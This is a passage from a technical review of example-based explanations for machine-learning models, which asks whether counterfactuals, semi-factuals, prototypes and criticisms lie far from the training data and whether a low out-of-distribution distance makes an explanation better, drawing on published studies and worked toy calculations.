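### Is the boundary sparse?

Counterfactuals and semi-factuals are expected to lie further out because they sit near the boundary between classes, and that boundary is assumed to run through a region with few cases. This assumption, called low-density separation, is more plausible for cats and aeroplanes, since few things look like a mix of the two, than for loans, where applicants vary gradually and the bank has to choose a cutoff.

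A small calculation shows when the assumption holds. Suppose cases have one feature and belong to two equally common classes, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, centred at −c and +c. The best boundary between the classes is at 0. With one feature, the expected distance to the nearest case is inversely proportional to density.

| Centres | Density at the boundary | Density at a class centre | Expected distance at the boundary, relative to a centre |
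|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and +2 | 0.054 | 0.200 | 3.7 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.9 |

When the centres are four units apart, a case at the boundary is expected to be 3.7 times as far from its nearest neighbour as a case at a centre. When they are one unit apart, the curves overlap so much that the data are densest at the boundary, so a case there is expected to be closer to its nearest neighbour than a case at a centre.

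The two densities are equal when c is about 1.1. At that distance, the best possible classifier gets 13% of cases wrong, compared with 2% for centres at ±2 and 31% for centres at ±0.5. In this example, boundary cases are therefore more isolated only if the classes are fairly easy to tell apart. The threshold will differ in real data, but the same principle should apply. Yampolsky and colleagues' forests had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.98 on blood alcohol records, but only 0.76 on diabetes records and 0.67 on German credit records. Low-density separation is therefore more plausible for the first two datasets.

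The assumption is less safe when one class is more common than the other. Suppose 90% of applicants repay and 10% default, with centres at −1.5 and +1.5. The best boundary is then at +0.73, closer to the defaulters' centre. The data density is 0.059 at the boundary but only 0.044 at the defaulters' centre, so a prototype of the defaulters has a larger expected distance from the training data than a boundary case. If the classes were equally common, with the same centres, the boundary case would have the larger expected distance.

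The result also depends on the reference set. If we measure distance only to cases of the same class, the boundary is always sparser than the centre in this example, because each bell curve falls steadily from its peak. The expected distance at the boundary is then 7.4 times that at the centre for centres at ±2, and 1.13 times for centres at ±0.5. In their 2023 survey of semi-factuals, Aryal and Keane report an earlier argument by Doyle and colleagues that cases near the boundary are more likely to be outliers in their class and therefore less convincing. This can be true even of cases that have many close neighbours on the other side of the boundary.

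The effect shrinks as features are added, because distance then depends less on density. If both classes also vary in 19 other features that don't distinguish them, the density at a centre is still 3.7 times the density at the midpoint, but the expected distance is only 1.07 times as large at the midpoint as at a centre.

Finally, a distance function can create a gap that isn't in the data. When Rhodes and colleagues plotted the Sonar dataset with RF-GAP, most of the misclassified cases lay between the two classes or inside the wrong one, but with the original proximity, the classes looked almost completely separate. A researcher who saw only the second plot would conclude that the boundary was nearly empty.

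### Are the examples at the boundary?

Even if data are sparse near the boundary, a retrieved counterfactual may not lie near it. Which case counts as the nearest unlike neighbour depends on whether its class is the recorded outcome, as in Yampolsky and colleagues' definition, or the model's prediction.

Suppose we have 1,000 cases from the example with centres at −2 and +2, and a query at −2. If "unlike" means that the model predicts a different class, the nearest unlike neighbour is the first case past the boundary at 0. If it means that the recorded outcome is different, the nearest unlike neighbour is the member of the other class closest to the query, typically at about −1. Many members of the query's class lie around that point, and the density there is more than twice that at the boundary.

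Semi-factuals vary even more, because researchers define them in two ways. Yampolsky and colleagues choose the case in the query's class that is furthest from the query. Others look for the last case before the boundary. Kenny and Keane's method generates images that move gradually towards the other class and stops just before the prediction changes. A method that Aryal and Keane call Local-Region fits a simple model around the query and picks the neighbour closest to that model's boundary. A third method for finding such a case starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and retrieves the case in the query's class that is most similar to that neighbour.

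The table shows the typical distance from each example to the nearest of the other training cases, whatever their class.

| Example for a query at −2 | Class is the recorded outcome | Class is the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype at the class centre | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Same-class case closest to that neighbour | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Furthest case of the same class | 0.4 or 0.003 | 0.3 |

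The furthest case has two values under recorded outcomes because a case can be far from the query in two ways. Half the time it is at about −5.2, at the outer edge of the data, where the next case is 0.4 away. The other half of the time it is at about +1.2, in the middle of the other class, where it has close neighbours and the model gets it wrong.

The two kinds of semi-factual score high for different reasons. The last case before the boundary scores high only if the boundary is sparse, and with centres at ±0.5 it would score slightly lower than a prototype. The furthest case scores high when it is at the outer edge of its class, even if there is no gap between the classes. Its score is then about 30 times that of a boundary case in the table, but this gives no information about the boundary.

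Yampolsky and colleagues give the same explanation for counterfactuals and semi-factuals, which is that they approximate the boundary. Their MNIST plot, which shows a single query chosen at random, fits this explanation only for the counterfactual. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, while the semi-factual lies further from it.

### Foreign inputs and decision boundaries

Some evidence for a link between isolation and boundaries comes from research on detecting foreign inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio built a detector on the idea that such inputs lie closer to decision boundaries. For each input x, it finds a counterfactual in every other class and calculates:

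score of x = average over the other classes of (distance from x to its counterfactual) / (distance from x to the average training case)

One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The average distance between latent representations was 0.14 for new photographs of the same kind and 0.07 for photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the network was not trained on. These figures are for counterfactuals found with NICE, which adapts the nearest unlike neighbour. When the neighbour itself served as the counterfactual, the averages were 0.32 and 0.19.

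Foreign inputs scored lower both times. But the score is a ratio, so an input twice as far from the average training case gets half the score at the same distance from the boundaries. The averages alone therefore don't show that the house numbers were closer to the boundaries in absolute terms. The two sets of figures also suggest that the nearest unlike neighbour often lies well past the boundary, since NICE found counterfactuals less than half as far away.

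If closeness to a boundary and distance from the training data measured the same thing, detectors based on them would flag the same inputs. Stoica and colleagues compared their detector with one that uses the distance to a near neighbour in the training data, a measure closely related to out-of-distribution distance. In this table, a score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 means perfect separation from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

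| Foreign images | Distance to training images | Distance to boundaries, with NICE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.8 | 98.7 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Textures | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| Places (Places365) | 91.8 | 86.8 |

Both detectors work, so foreign images tend to be far from the training data and, by this score, close to boundaries. But each does better on different images. The gap between them was wider for a network trained on 100 classes, where the boundary detector averaged 97.1 when it used nearest unlike neighbours and the neighbour detector averaged 82.9. Stoica and colleagues suggest that more boundaries make their score more accurate.

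The expectation about counterfactuals also assumes that inputs near boundaries tend to be foreign. In the experiments, foreign inputs tended to be near boundaries, but this doesn't mean that the reverse is true. When the detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar photographs, it flags 94% of the house numbers. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are house numbers and the rest are familiar photographs, it flags 94 house numbers and 495 familiar photographs, so only about one in six of the flagged inputs is foreign. For pictures of places, it would be about one in eleven. Most inputs near a boundary can therefore be familiar ones that are hard to classify.

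Stoica and colleagues also distinguish new kinds of input from merely confusing ones. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The training images closest to the 8 included 2s that were nearer than any 3, and none looked much like the 8. An untidy 3 that could pass for a 2 might lie just as close to the boundary, but its out-of-distribution distance would be small because the training data contains other untidy 3s.

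## Do measured distances follow the expected order?

Yampolsky and colleagues measured out-of-distribution distance for all four kinds of example on the same five datasets. Prototypes had the lowest score on every dataset, as expected. The order of criticisms, counterfactuals and semi-factuals varied by dataset.

### The random-forest study

Four of the datasets are public: 393 diabetes records, 2,002 blood alcohol records, German credit records, and MNIST images of the digits 4 and 9, which are easy to confuse. The fifth covers 4,002 investment funds in three categories, with 14 numerical and 2 categorical features. The digit images probably have 64 pixels instead of MNIST's usual 784, because they came from the software library scikit-learn, which includes a set of that size, and each differed from its counterfactual in only about 38 pixels.

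Yampolsky and colleagues split each dataset into five folds with the same mix of classes, selected and scored the examples on each fold, and averaged the results. They chose prototypes either with k-medoids, which extends the medoid to several prototypes per class, or by total proximity to neighbours of the same class. With the second method, they removed each chosen case and its neighbours before choosing the next. The criticisms were the cases with the highest witness values. For counterfactuals and semi-factuals, they used each case in the dataset as the query.

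Classifying each case by its nearest k-medoids prototype gave an average F1 score across the five datasets of 0.78 with RF-GAP and 0.68 with L2 distance. The best RF-GAP prototypes scored slightly higher than the forest itself on diabetes (0.78 against 0.76) and German credit (0.68 against 0.67), so they seem to represent their classes well.

The table gives the average out-of-distribution distances. Ranges cover the two ways of choosing prototypes.

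| Dataset | Prototypes | Criticisms | Counterfactuals | Semi-factuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.24–0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| German credit | 0.36–0.39 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Funds | 0.0 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Prototypes score lowest on all five datasets. This is unlikely to be luck, because random rankings of the four kinds of example would produce it about once in a thousand times. The other three kinds have no stable order. Counterfactuals score highest on blood alcohol and MNIST, but lowest of the three on diabetes and, narrowly, on German credit. On the funds dataset, all three lie within about 0.05 of each other.

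### Where counterfactuals score highest

The results fit the idea that data is sparser near the boundary when the classes are easy to tell apart. On blood alcohol and MNIST, where the forests made very few errors, the counterfactuals scored roughly ten times as high as the prototypes. On diabetes and German credit, where the forests did much worse, they scored less than twice as high. But with only four datasets, the two easiest would show the two largest ratios one time in six by chance.

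A forest-based distance can also produce this pattern without any gap in the data. Suppose 100 applicants have evenly spaced credit scores and the bank approved the upper half. Each tree needs only one split, whose position shifts a little with the bootstrap sample. Neighbouring applicants deep inside a class always share a leaf, so by the original proximity their distance is 0. The split sometimes separates the two applicants on either side of the boundary from their neighbours, so their nearest distance averages about 0.16. They look more isolated than the others despite the even spacing. L2 distance doesn't have this problem, so L2 scores would help show whether the boundary is really sparse.

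It is also doubtful that the counterfactuals lie close to the boundary. Their average distance from the query was 0.95 on MNIST and 0.99 on the funds data, on a scale where 1 normally means that the two cases never share a leaf. The semi-factuals, chosen to be as far away as possible, were at 0.99 and 1.00. The diabetes counterfactuals had a sparsity score of 0.135. This score is one divided by the number of features that differ, so 0.135 corresponds to more than seven of the eight features that Aryal and Keane list for this dataset. Yampolsky and colleagues nevertheless interpret their sparsity scores as a sign that few features need to change.

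### A second measure and a problem of scale

The study also reports an outlier score, which divides the number of cases in a class by the sum of an example's squared proximities. This score is also higher for criticisms than for prototypes, but the gap varies a lot between datasets. On diabetes, criticisms scored about 93 and prototypes 19. On MNIST, criticisms scored 5.5 and prototypes 4.9, although the criticisms' out-of-distribution distance was at least twice as large as the prototypes'.

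On the funds, the two measures put the examples in different orders:

| Funds | Out-of-distribution distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.0 | 40 |
| Criticisms | 0.84 | 5,105 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.88 | 373 |
| Semi-factuals | 0.89 | 4,944 |

Criticisms are the most unusual examples by outlier score, but by distance they are the least isolated of the three non-prototype kinds. Counterfactuals and semi-factuals have almost the same distance, but their outlier scores differ by a factor of 13. The order therefore depends on the measure used, even within a single study.

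Yampolsky and colleagues say they calculated distance-based measures with both L2 distance and RF-GAP, but they report one score for each case and say which distance they used only for the funds (RF-GAP). The other scores probably also come from RF-GAP, since the semi-factuals' distances from their queries are all just below 1.

But many of the scores are too low for RF-GAP as Rhodes and colleagues define it. A case that shares its leaves only with an exact duplicate has a distance of about 0.37, and no case can score much lower unless the forest has very few trees. Most of the prototype scores are far below that. The outlier scores are also too low. A case's RF-GAP proximities sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1, and the outlier score can't be smaller than the number of cases in the class. The fund prototypes score 40, but the average category has more than 1,300 funds.

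Yampolsky and colleagues may have rescaled the proximities or used a different kind of proximity. If they treated all examples in a dataset the same way, this needn't affect the order. But if they scored prototypes with one distance and counterfactuals with another, comparing their scores would mean little.

The score of 0.0 for the fund prototypes is also unexplained. The prototypes may have stayed in the reference set, but then the other retrieved examples should also have scored 0. The data may instead contain duplicates, since fund companies often sell one portfolio in several share classes. Identical records have a distance of 0 under L2 or the original proximity, but not under unscaled RF-GAP. It seems safest to disregard this score. Prototypes still have the lowest scores on the other four datasets.

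### How the selection rules affect the scores

Prototypes score low partly because of how they are selected. One of the two selection methods adds up a case's proximities to its nearest neighbours and takes the case with the highest total. With the same distance function, the out-of-distribution distance is one minus the largest proximity, so this method selects almost directly for a low score. K-medoids is less closely connected to the score, but its prototypes scored lower on three of the four public datasets. The low scores therefore don't depend on the first method's formula, though they are to be expected when choosing central cases.

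Yampolsky and colleagues address such circularity by accepting a result only if L2 distance and RF-GAP agree. This works for comparing distance functions, for example to decide whether RF-GAP finds better semi-factuals than L2. It doesn't help much in comparing prototypes with counterfactuals. A prototype is surrounded by similar cases, so it has close neighbours by almost any reasonable distance and would usually score low on both measures.

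Semi-factuals are chosen as the furthest cases of the query's class, so they reveal little about the boundary, and they may not even be extreme. Their average distance from the query was above 0.999 on the diabetes, blood alcohol and German credit datasets. Many cases of the same class probably share no leaf with the query and therefore tie for furthest. If so, the choice depends on how the software breaks ties, and the semi-factuals may be closer to an arbitrary selection from the class than to a set of extreme cases.

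The averages also rest on different numbers of cases. The MNIST fold that Yampolsky and colleagues plotted had only two prototypes. The counterfactual average covers every query, but one training case can be the nearest unlike neighbour of many queries and is counted each time. The published averages include no measure of how much they varied between folds.

### Does a high score show that the model is sensitive?

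Yampolsky and colleagues interpret high distances as a sign that the model is sensitive. This makes some sense for a forest-based distance, because cases are far apart only if many trees separate them. Their figures allow a rough test, because they include a measure called robustness, the largest change in output relative to a small change in input. Despite its name, a higher value means greater sensitivity.

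| Dataset | Distance, semi-factuals | Distance, counterfactuals | Sensitivity, semi-factuals | Sensitivity, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.58 | 0.43 | 59.4 | 48.8 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| German credit | 0.65 | 0.58 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 4.7 | 15.1 |
| Funds | 0.89 | 0.88 | 86.3 | 89.8 |

The kind of example that lies farther from the training data also has the higher sensitivity on three of the five datasets (diabetes, German credit and MNIST), but not on blood alcohol or the funds. Chance alone would produce at least three matches out of five half the time. The differences on the funds are small, but blood alcohol is a clear exception because counterfactuals there are 2.5 times as far out as semi-factuals, yet their sensitivity is about 40% lower.

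These figures may not describe the model. Aryal and Keane's 2024 comparison of semi-factual methods used the same formula to measure how much an explanation changes when the query changes slightly. Yampolsky and colleagues introduce the measure similarly, as an explanation's robustness to such changes, but later treat the results as the forest's sensitivity. A better test would alter each example's features slightly, record how much the forest's vote changes, and check whether more distant examples show larger changes.

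### Comparisons among semi-factuals

In a 2023 benchmark, Aryal and Keane compared extreme semi-factuals with ones near the boundary. They tested five methods on seven tabular datasets, ranging from 392 diabetes records to 39,239 Lending Club loans, and used every case as a query. Their method, Most Distant Neighbour, picks a case of the query's class that differs as much as possible in one feature while sharing others. The older methods were Local-Region and three versions of KLEOR, which looks for cases of the query's class that are close to the query's nearest unlike neighbour.

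Aryal and Keane measured the Mahalanobis distance from each semi-factual to the query's class. Most Distant Neighbour ranked fourth of the five methods, and they suggest that it was probably finding outliers. They didn't test this, and Mahalanobis distance can't confirm it because it doesn't measure how close a point is to its neighbours. If 200 applicants all ask for the largest loan a bank offers, each is far from the average applicant but has 199 others close by.

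The 2024 comparison used L2 distance to the nearest training case, which does distinguish these situations. It included a revised version of Most Distant Neighbour that gives more weight to shared features. These are the normalised scores on the three datasets that Yampolsky and colleagues also used:

| Dataset | Most Distant Neighbour | KLEOR | Local-Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
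| Diabetes | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.258 |
| German credit | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.302 |

KLEOR's examples were closer to the data than Most Distant Neighbour's on five of the seven datasets, but the largest gap was 0.03. If Most Distant Neighbour often picks isolated cases, the average distance barely reflects it, though the revised scoring may have made its choices less extreme.

The dataset affects the scores much more than the method does. All three methods score at least six times as high on German credit as on blood alcohol. This is probably partly because German credit has 20 features and 1,000 cases, while blood alcohol has 5 features and about 2,000 cases. In the random-forest study, prototypes and criticisms also scored lowest on blood alcohol and highest on German credit among these three datasets.

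A 2026 study by Aryal and Keane again measured the distance to the nearest training case, for about 38,000 queries on five datasets. On most datasets, their new method's semi-factuals were closer to the data than the best ones from an ensemble of eight older methods. Some of this advantage comes from the new method's design, which rejects candidates whose estimated log density is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the data's average. The study compares only semi-factuals, so it can't show how they rank against prototypes, criticisms or counterfactuals.

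### The missing control

None of these studies reports the average score of a randomly chosen training case, so the scores of 0.24 for diabetes prototypes and 0.43 for counterfactuals can be interpreted in two ways. The counterfactuals are unusual if a typical record scores 0.25, but if it scores 0.43, they are ordinary and the prototypes are unusually central.

The eight loan applications from the earlier example show how this can happen. With L2 distance and each application used once as the query, the averages are:

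| Examples | Average distance | Relative to a random application |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes (R2 and A3) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Random application | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Semi-factuals (furthest of the same class) | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Criticism (A4) | 4.0 | 2.67 |

Counterfactuals score 50% higher than prototypes, but they are no more isolated than an application drawn at random. Their average also comes from only three different applications, and one of these, R4, is the counterfactual for four of the eight queries.

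This baseline is the average distance from each training case to its nearest neighbour, which takes little computation. Dividing an example's score by it gives the last column of the table. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) similarly divided the distance between a query and its generated counterfactual by a baseline for each dataset, because distances vary with the feature space. One step of its method produced counterfactuals at about 1.2 times the baseline on average, and at 1.55 times on the Liver dataset.

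The average distance between random pairs, which *Unifying VXAI* lists as a way to normalise distances, can't replace this baseline, because random pairs are usually much further apart than nearest neighbours. For the eight applications, the averages are 4.34 for random pairs and 1.5 for nearest neighbours.

A full control experiment would also need random cases with the same mix of classes as the examples they are compared with. The German credit dataset has 700 good and 300 bad credit risks, so if every case is a query, 70% of the counterfactuals come from the smaller class. If bad risks are more spread out than good ones, counterfactuals will score higher for that reason alone. For prototypes, researchers could draw many random sets of the same size and count how often one scores as low as the prototypes do.

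To test whether the boundary is sparse, researchers would also need to pair each counterfactual with a case from the query's own class that is about as far from the query. For example, if a refused applicant's nearest approved case is three steps away, its partner would be another refused applicant about three steps away, preferably one that the model classifies with confidence. Researchers would score both cases against all the training data, using L2 distance and RF-GAP, and publish both results for every fold. If the counterfactuals still scored higher than their partners under both distances, that would be good evidence that they come from a sparser region. If they scored higher only under RF-GAP, the likelier explanation would be the way forests place their splits.

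## Does a smaller distance make an example a better explanation?

Researchers who report out-of-distribution distance usually treat a lower score as better. This makes sense when someone has to act on a counterfactual. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that he would get the loan if he earned a million dollars more. That may be true of the model, but he can't act on it. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) that an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile similar to those of people who have repaid their loans. Such a profile has close neighbours in the bank's archive, so it gets a low score.

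The other reason is that training shapes a model's answers where there are training cases, so its answer to a very unusual case depends partly on accident. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this argument about explanations that pick out the most important words in a text. Researchers often test such an explanation by replacing words with a placeholder and recording how the model's confidence changes. Hase and colleagues imagine a model that learned to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a placeholder gives the model an input that never occurred in training, so its answer depends largely on its settings and on the random numbers it started from. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data, but an explanation based on this answer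 doesn't.

They then trained language models on both complete texts and texts with missing words. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. The explanations often scored worse for these models. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search could find a few words that preserved all of a standard model's confidence, but for the retrained models, keeping only the best words it found lowered confidence by about 15 points. The standard models' better scores therefore seem to come partly from their odd reactions to unfamiliar inputs.

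The argument probably applies to generated counterfactuals too. If a counterfactual describes an applicant unlike any in the archive, two networks trained on that archive from different random starts may disagree about it. The bank's explanation is still accurate for the network it uses, but it may depend more on the random start than on the archive. Researchers could check this more directly by training several networks and counting how many put the counterfactual in the intended class, since distance only indicates where disagreement is likely.

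### Evidence from comparisons of methods

The strongest numbers in favour of low distance come from Kenny and Keane. Their method finds latent features of an image that would be rare in the target class, and replaces their values with typical ones. A generative model then turns the altered features into a picture. They compared it with four other methods on 163 MNIST digits:

| Method | Distance to nearest training image | Certainty | Substitutability |
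|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and Keane's | 0.41 | 0.99 | 69% |
| The four others | 0.99–1.03 | 0.50–0.62 | 35–44% |

To measure certainty, the researchers ran the network 1,000 times with random parts switched off and averaged its answers, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. To measure substitutability, they trained a simple classifier on the generated images alone, tested it on real digits, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on real images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their method's distance was 1.17, compared with 1.48 and 1.50 for two competing methods.

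In the MNIST results, distance and certainty had a correlation of about −0.8, so the network tended to be more certain about images closer to the training data. Kenny and Keane take this to suggest that grounding a counterfactual in the training data makes it more plausible. But the four rival methods have almost the same average distance, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between their images and those of the new method. Two of the rival methods also stop changing an image as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, where a network is bound to be uncertain. The correlation could be much weaker among images from a single method.

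The new method's low distance is also partly built in, because the method gives latent features typical values and the distance is measured between latent features. Substitutability is better evidence, since the simple classifier works with pixels and has to recognise real digits. It suggests that the new method's images look more like the digits they are supposed to show. Kenny and Keane didn't test whether the images help anyone understand the network.

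*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that measures of explanation quality should rely less on distance and more on estimates of uncertainty. If the correlation between distance and uncertainty held within each method, switching from one to the other would change few rankings of digit images. But scoring by certainty has its own bias, because examples deep inside the target class score higher than ones that show where the boundary lies.

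In the 2024 comparison of semi-factuals by Aryal and Keane, a method that retrieves real cases came closest to the data on five of the seven datasets. On the Adult census dataset, the three retrieval methods scored between 0.046 and 0.069, while the five that generate cases scored between 0.062 and 0.201.

The measure partly guarantees this result. A retrieved example comes from the data, so its distance can't exceed the ordinary gaps between real cases, whereas a generator can put an example anywhere. The two exceptions are more informative. C2C-VAE had the lowest score on the diabetes records and on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records. This generator compresses the query and a case of the other class into short lists of numbers, blends them, and expands the result. Blending probably pulls unusual values towards the middle, so the generated cases can lie in denser regions than many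 real ones.

Being closer to the data didn't make the examples better semi-factuals in other respects. On the diabetes data, the three methods with the closest examples, C2C-VAE and two that retrieve cases, changed seven or eight of the eight features. C2C-VAE's examples were also the easiest to confuse with counterfactuals. A method adapted from Kenny and Keane's usually changed only one feature, but its examples were farther from the data (0.254, compared with 0.158 for C2C-VAE). A patient who wants to know whether his weight matters would probably learn more from an example that changes only his weight.

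### Close to the data but misleading

An image can be close to the training data and still explain nothing. An adversarial example made from a training image, for instance, differs from it by an edit too small to see. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) point out that searching only for the closest input that the model classifies differently produces such an example. Like Vaeth and colleagues, they therefore also require a minimum density. They measure it in the target class because the altered image may still be typical of its original class. For example, a picture of a 3 that the network now classifies as an 8 looks like thousands of other 3s, but its distance from real 8s would be much larger.

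Measuring in latent space can also help because an invisible edit must still change the latent features to change the network's answer. In Kenny and Keane's experiment, a search for minimal edits produced counterfactuals with an average latent distance of 1.02, although some of the edits were too small to see.

In 2019, Laugel and colleagues described a subtler fault in what they call unjustified counterfactuals. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the target class without leaving the region where the model predicts that class. Otherwise it lies in an isolated pocket that may exist only because of a quirk in training.

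The eight loan applications from the earlier example show why a low distance doesn't rule this out. Suppose the bank's classifier approves everyone with a credit score above 525 but also, for no good reason, everyone between 370 and 380. R2 was refused with a score of 350. The smallest change that would get him approved is raising his score to just over 370, and 375 is a slightly safer suggestion. The counterfactual with a score of 375 is half a step from R2, so its out-of-distribution distance is 0.5, lower than that of any real application on file. But nobody with a score between 370 and 380 has ever repaid a loan, and the bank may well stop approving scores in that range the next time it trains the model.

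Restricting the reference set to correctly classified approvals exposes this pocket, since the nearest of these approvals, A1, is 4.5 steps away. But it wouldn't expose a pocket near A1. If the classifier approves scores from 550 to 560, refuses those from 560 to 570 and approves everything above that, a counterfactual at 555 is only 0.9 steps from A1 and still cut off from it. Whether a counterfactual is justified depends on the model's answers between the two cases, which distance doesn't measure, so someone has to query the model along possible paths.

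*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites Laugel and colleagues' finding that up to 30% of explanations can be out of distribution in some domains. A distance score might flag many of these, but it would miss those close to real cases.

### Plausible or faithful

A counterfactual can avoid both of these faults and still reveal little about the model. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it very probably belongs to the real distribution of cases in the target class, and faithful if it very probably belongs to the distribution the model has learned for that class. The two distributions can differ greatly if the model has learned something strange.

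Suppose the bank's model approves sensible applications, but also approves any request above $1 million because no such request occurred in training. One explanation method only produces counterfactuals that resemble typical approved applications. From these, refused applicants learn that the model would approve them if they raised their credit scores and asked for $10,000. This is useful to them, and the counterfactuals lie close to the training data. However, the method would give the same explanations for a model without the fault, so an auditor who read only these would never discover it. A counterfactual that asks for $2 million is useless to the applicant, but it reveals the fault to the auditor, and its large distance shows that the fault occurs far from the training data.

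Methods that use a generative model run this risk because that model learns the data separately from the classifier. If the generative model can produce only realistic digits, every counterfactual will be a realistic digit, even when the classifier would also classify noise as a digit. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, researchers can generate plausible counterfactuals for models that are also highly vulnerable to adversarial ones.

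An earlier algorithm by Altmeyer's group, ECCCo, instead looks for counterfactuals that match what the model has learned. According to the 2026 paper, these are plausible only if the model has learned a realistic picture of the data. Models that average several networks did well, as did joint energy-based models, which learn to generate data as well as classify it. If a method like this produces counterfactuals far from the training data for one model and close to it for another, the second model has probably learned a more realistic picture of its classes.

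*Counterfactual Training* turns this into a way of training models. During training, the algorithm repeatedly searches for counterfactuals. It penalises the model when finished counterfactuals differ from real cases of the target class, and uses unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the model must learn to resist. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the implausibility of counterfactuals fell by up to 90% and that the models became more robust to adversarial examples. Some of the fall in implausibility was to be expected, since the training penalises differences from real cases. The gain in robustness is a useful separate check, although the training targets that too.

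### When people need the unusual case

Criticisms are the exception to "lower is better" because they are meant to show what the prototypes leave out, but a higher distance isn't always better for them. A record with an impossible credit score could have the highest distance in the archive, yet a loan officer would learn more from the farm loans, even though each has many close neighbours.

Explanations of single predictions may need unusual cases as well. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that explain a prediction by showing the training cases that influenced it most. With photographs of dogs and fish, several of these methods kept showing the same ambiguous pictures. The paper calls these pictures class outliers, which are training cases that the model fits badly because they resemble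 another class. One method, relative influence, suppresses them. The table compares it with ordinary influence functions, using two examples per explanation.

| Measure | Influence functions | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the examples to the query | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Overlap between explanations of different queries | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.76 | 0.20 |

To measure correctness, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages, such as that every message in French is spam. They checked that the model had learned each rule, then asked for explanations of messages the rule covered. Correctness is the share of examples in an explanation that the rule also covered. Suppressing outliers made the examples more similar to the query and more varied, but it also removed most of the cases that showed why the model had made its decision. Relative influence treated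 these cases as outliers because messages that follow or break a planted rule are hard for the model to fit.

These outliers are not necessarily distant cases. A picture that could show a dog or a fish might have many neighbours, and a French message is isolated only if French messages are rare. But a filter that discards every example beyond some distance could do the same kind of damage, especially if the model has learned its rule from a few unusual cases.

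### An experiment with aliens

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used an online game to test whether people understand a model better when they see plausible examples. Participants chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the choice. Growth depended on one plant, but only when the amounts of two others met certain conditions. After every second round, participants saw which choices would have led to a better result.

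Kuhl and colleagues showed one group the closest counterfactuals, which changed a participant's choice as little as possible. The other group saw only combinations from the training data, which the researchers regarded as plausible, and they expected this group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74 after quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible one.

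The closest group did better in the game. Its lead grew gradually over the 12 rounds and was statistically significant in the last two (p = 0.017 for the difference in how the groups progressed). Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.112). The groups also didn't differ in how useful they found the feedback. The closest group showed no such advantage when asked which plants mattered. It made 2.9 correct judgements out of five and the plausible group made 3.2, which wasn't a significant difference.

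Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual more believable when it resembles their own choice, and may find larger differences harder to take in. Participants also knew nothing about alien diets, so a typical combination looked no more realistic to them than any other.

The experiment is weaker evidence against low distance than it seems. Kuhl and colleagues started with a dataset containing every combination of plants, then trained the model on about 11,000 of its 3.3 million records so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Combinations missing from the training data were therefore just as possible as the others. Restricting one group's counterfactuals to the training data made them less similar to the participants' choices, without protecting anyone from impossible advice. In a bank, where some combinations can't occur, the restriction would offer that protection.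 To isolate the effect of distance from the data, a study would need counterfactuals that change the query by the same amount but lie at different distances from the data.

### Counterfactuals that people draw

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals. They chose 50 digits that a network had misclassified and gave 42 students a simple drawing tool. For each digit, the students saw the wrong label and the right one, and edited the image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a smaller study, five people edited 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

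People made larger changes than most of the algorithms did, even when asked to change as little as possible. They added rotor blades to an image of a helicopter that the network had classified as a mushroom, while the algorithms altered scattered pixels. The images people edited were also closer to the prototypes of the correct class than any algorithm's were, according to a similarity measure based on the network's gradients.

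Delaney and colleagues then measured in several ways how well the digits fitted the data. Higher is better on all three measures in this table.

| Source of the image | Certainty | Substitutability | Local outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 43% | 0.04 |
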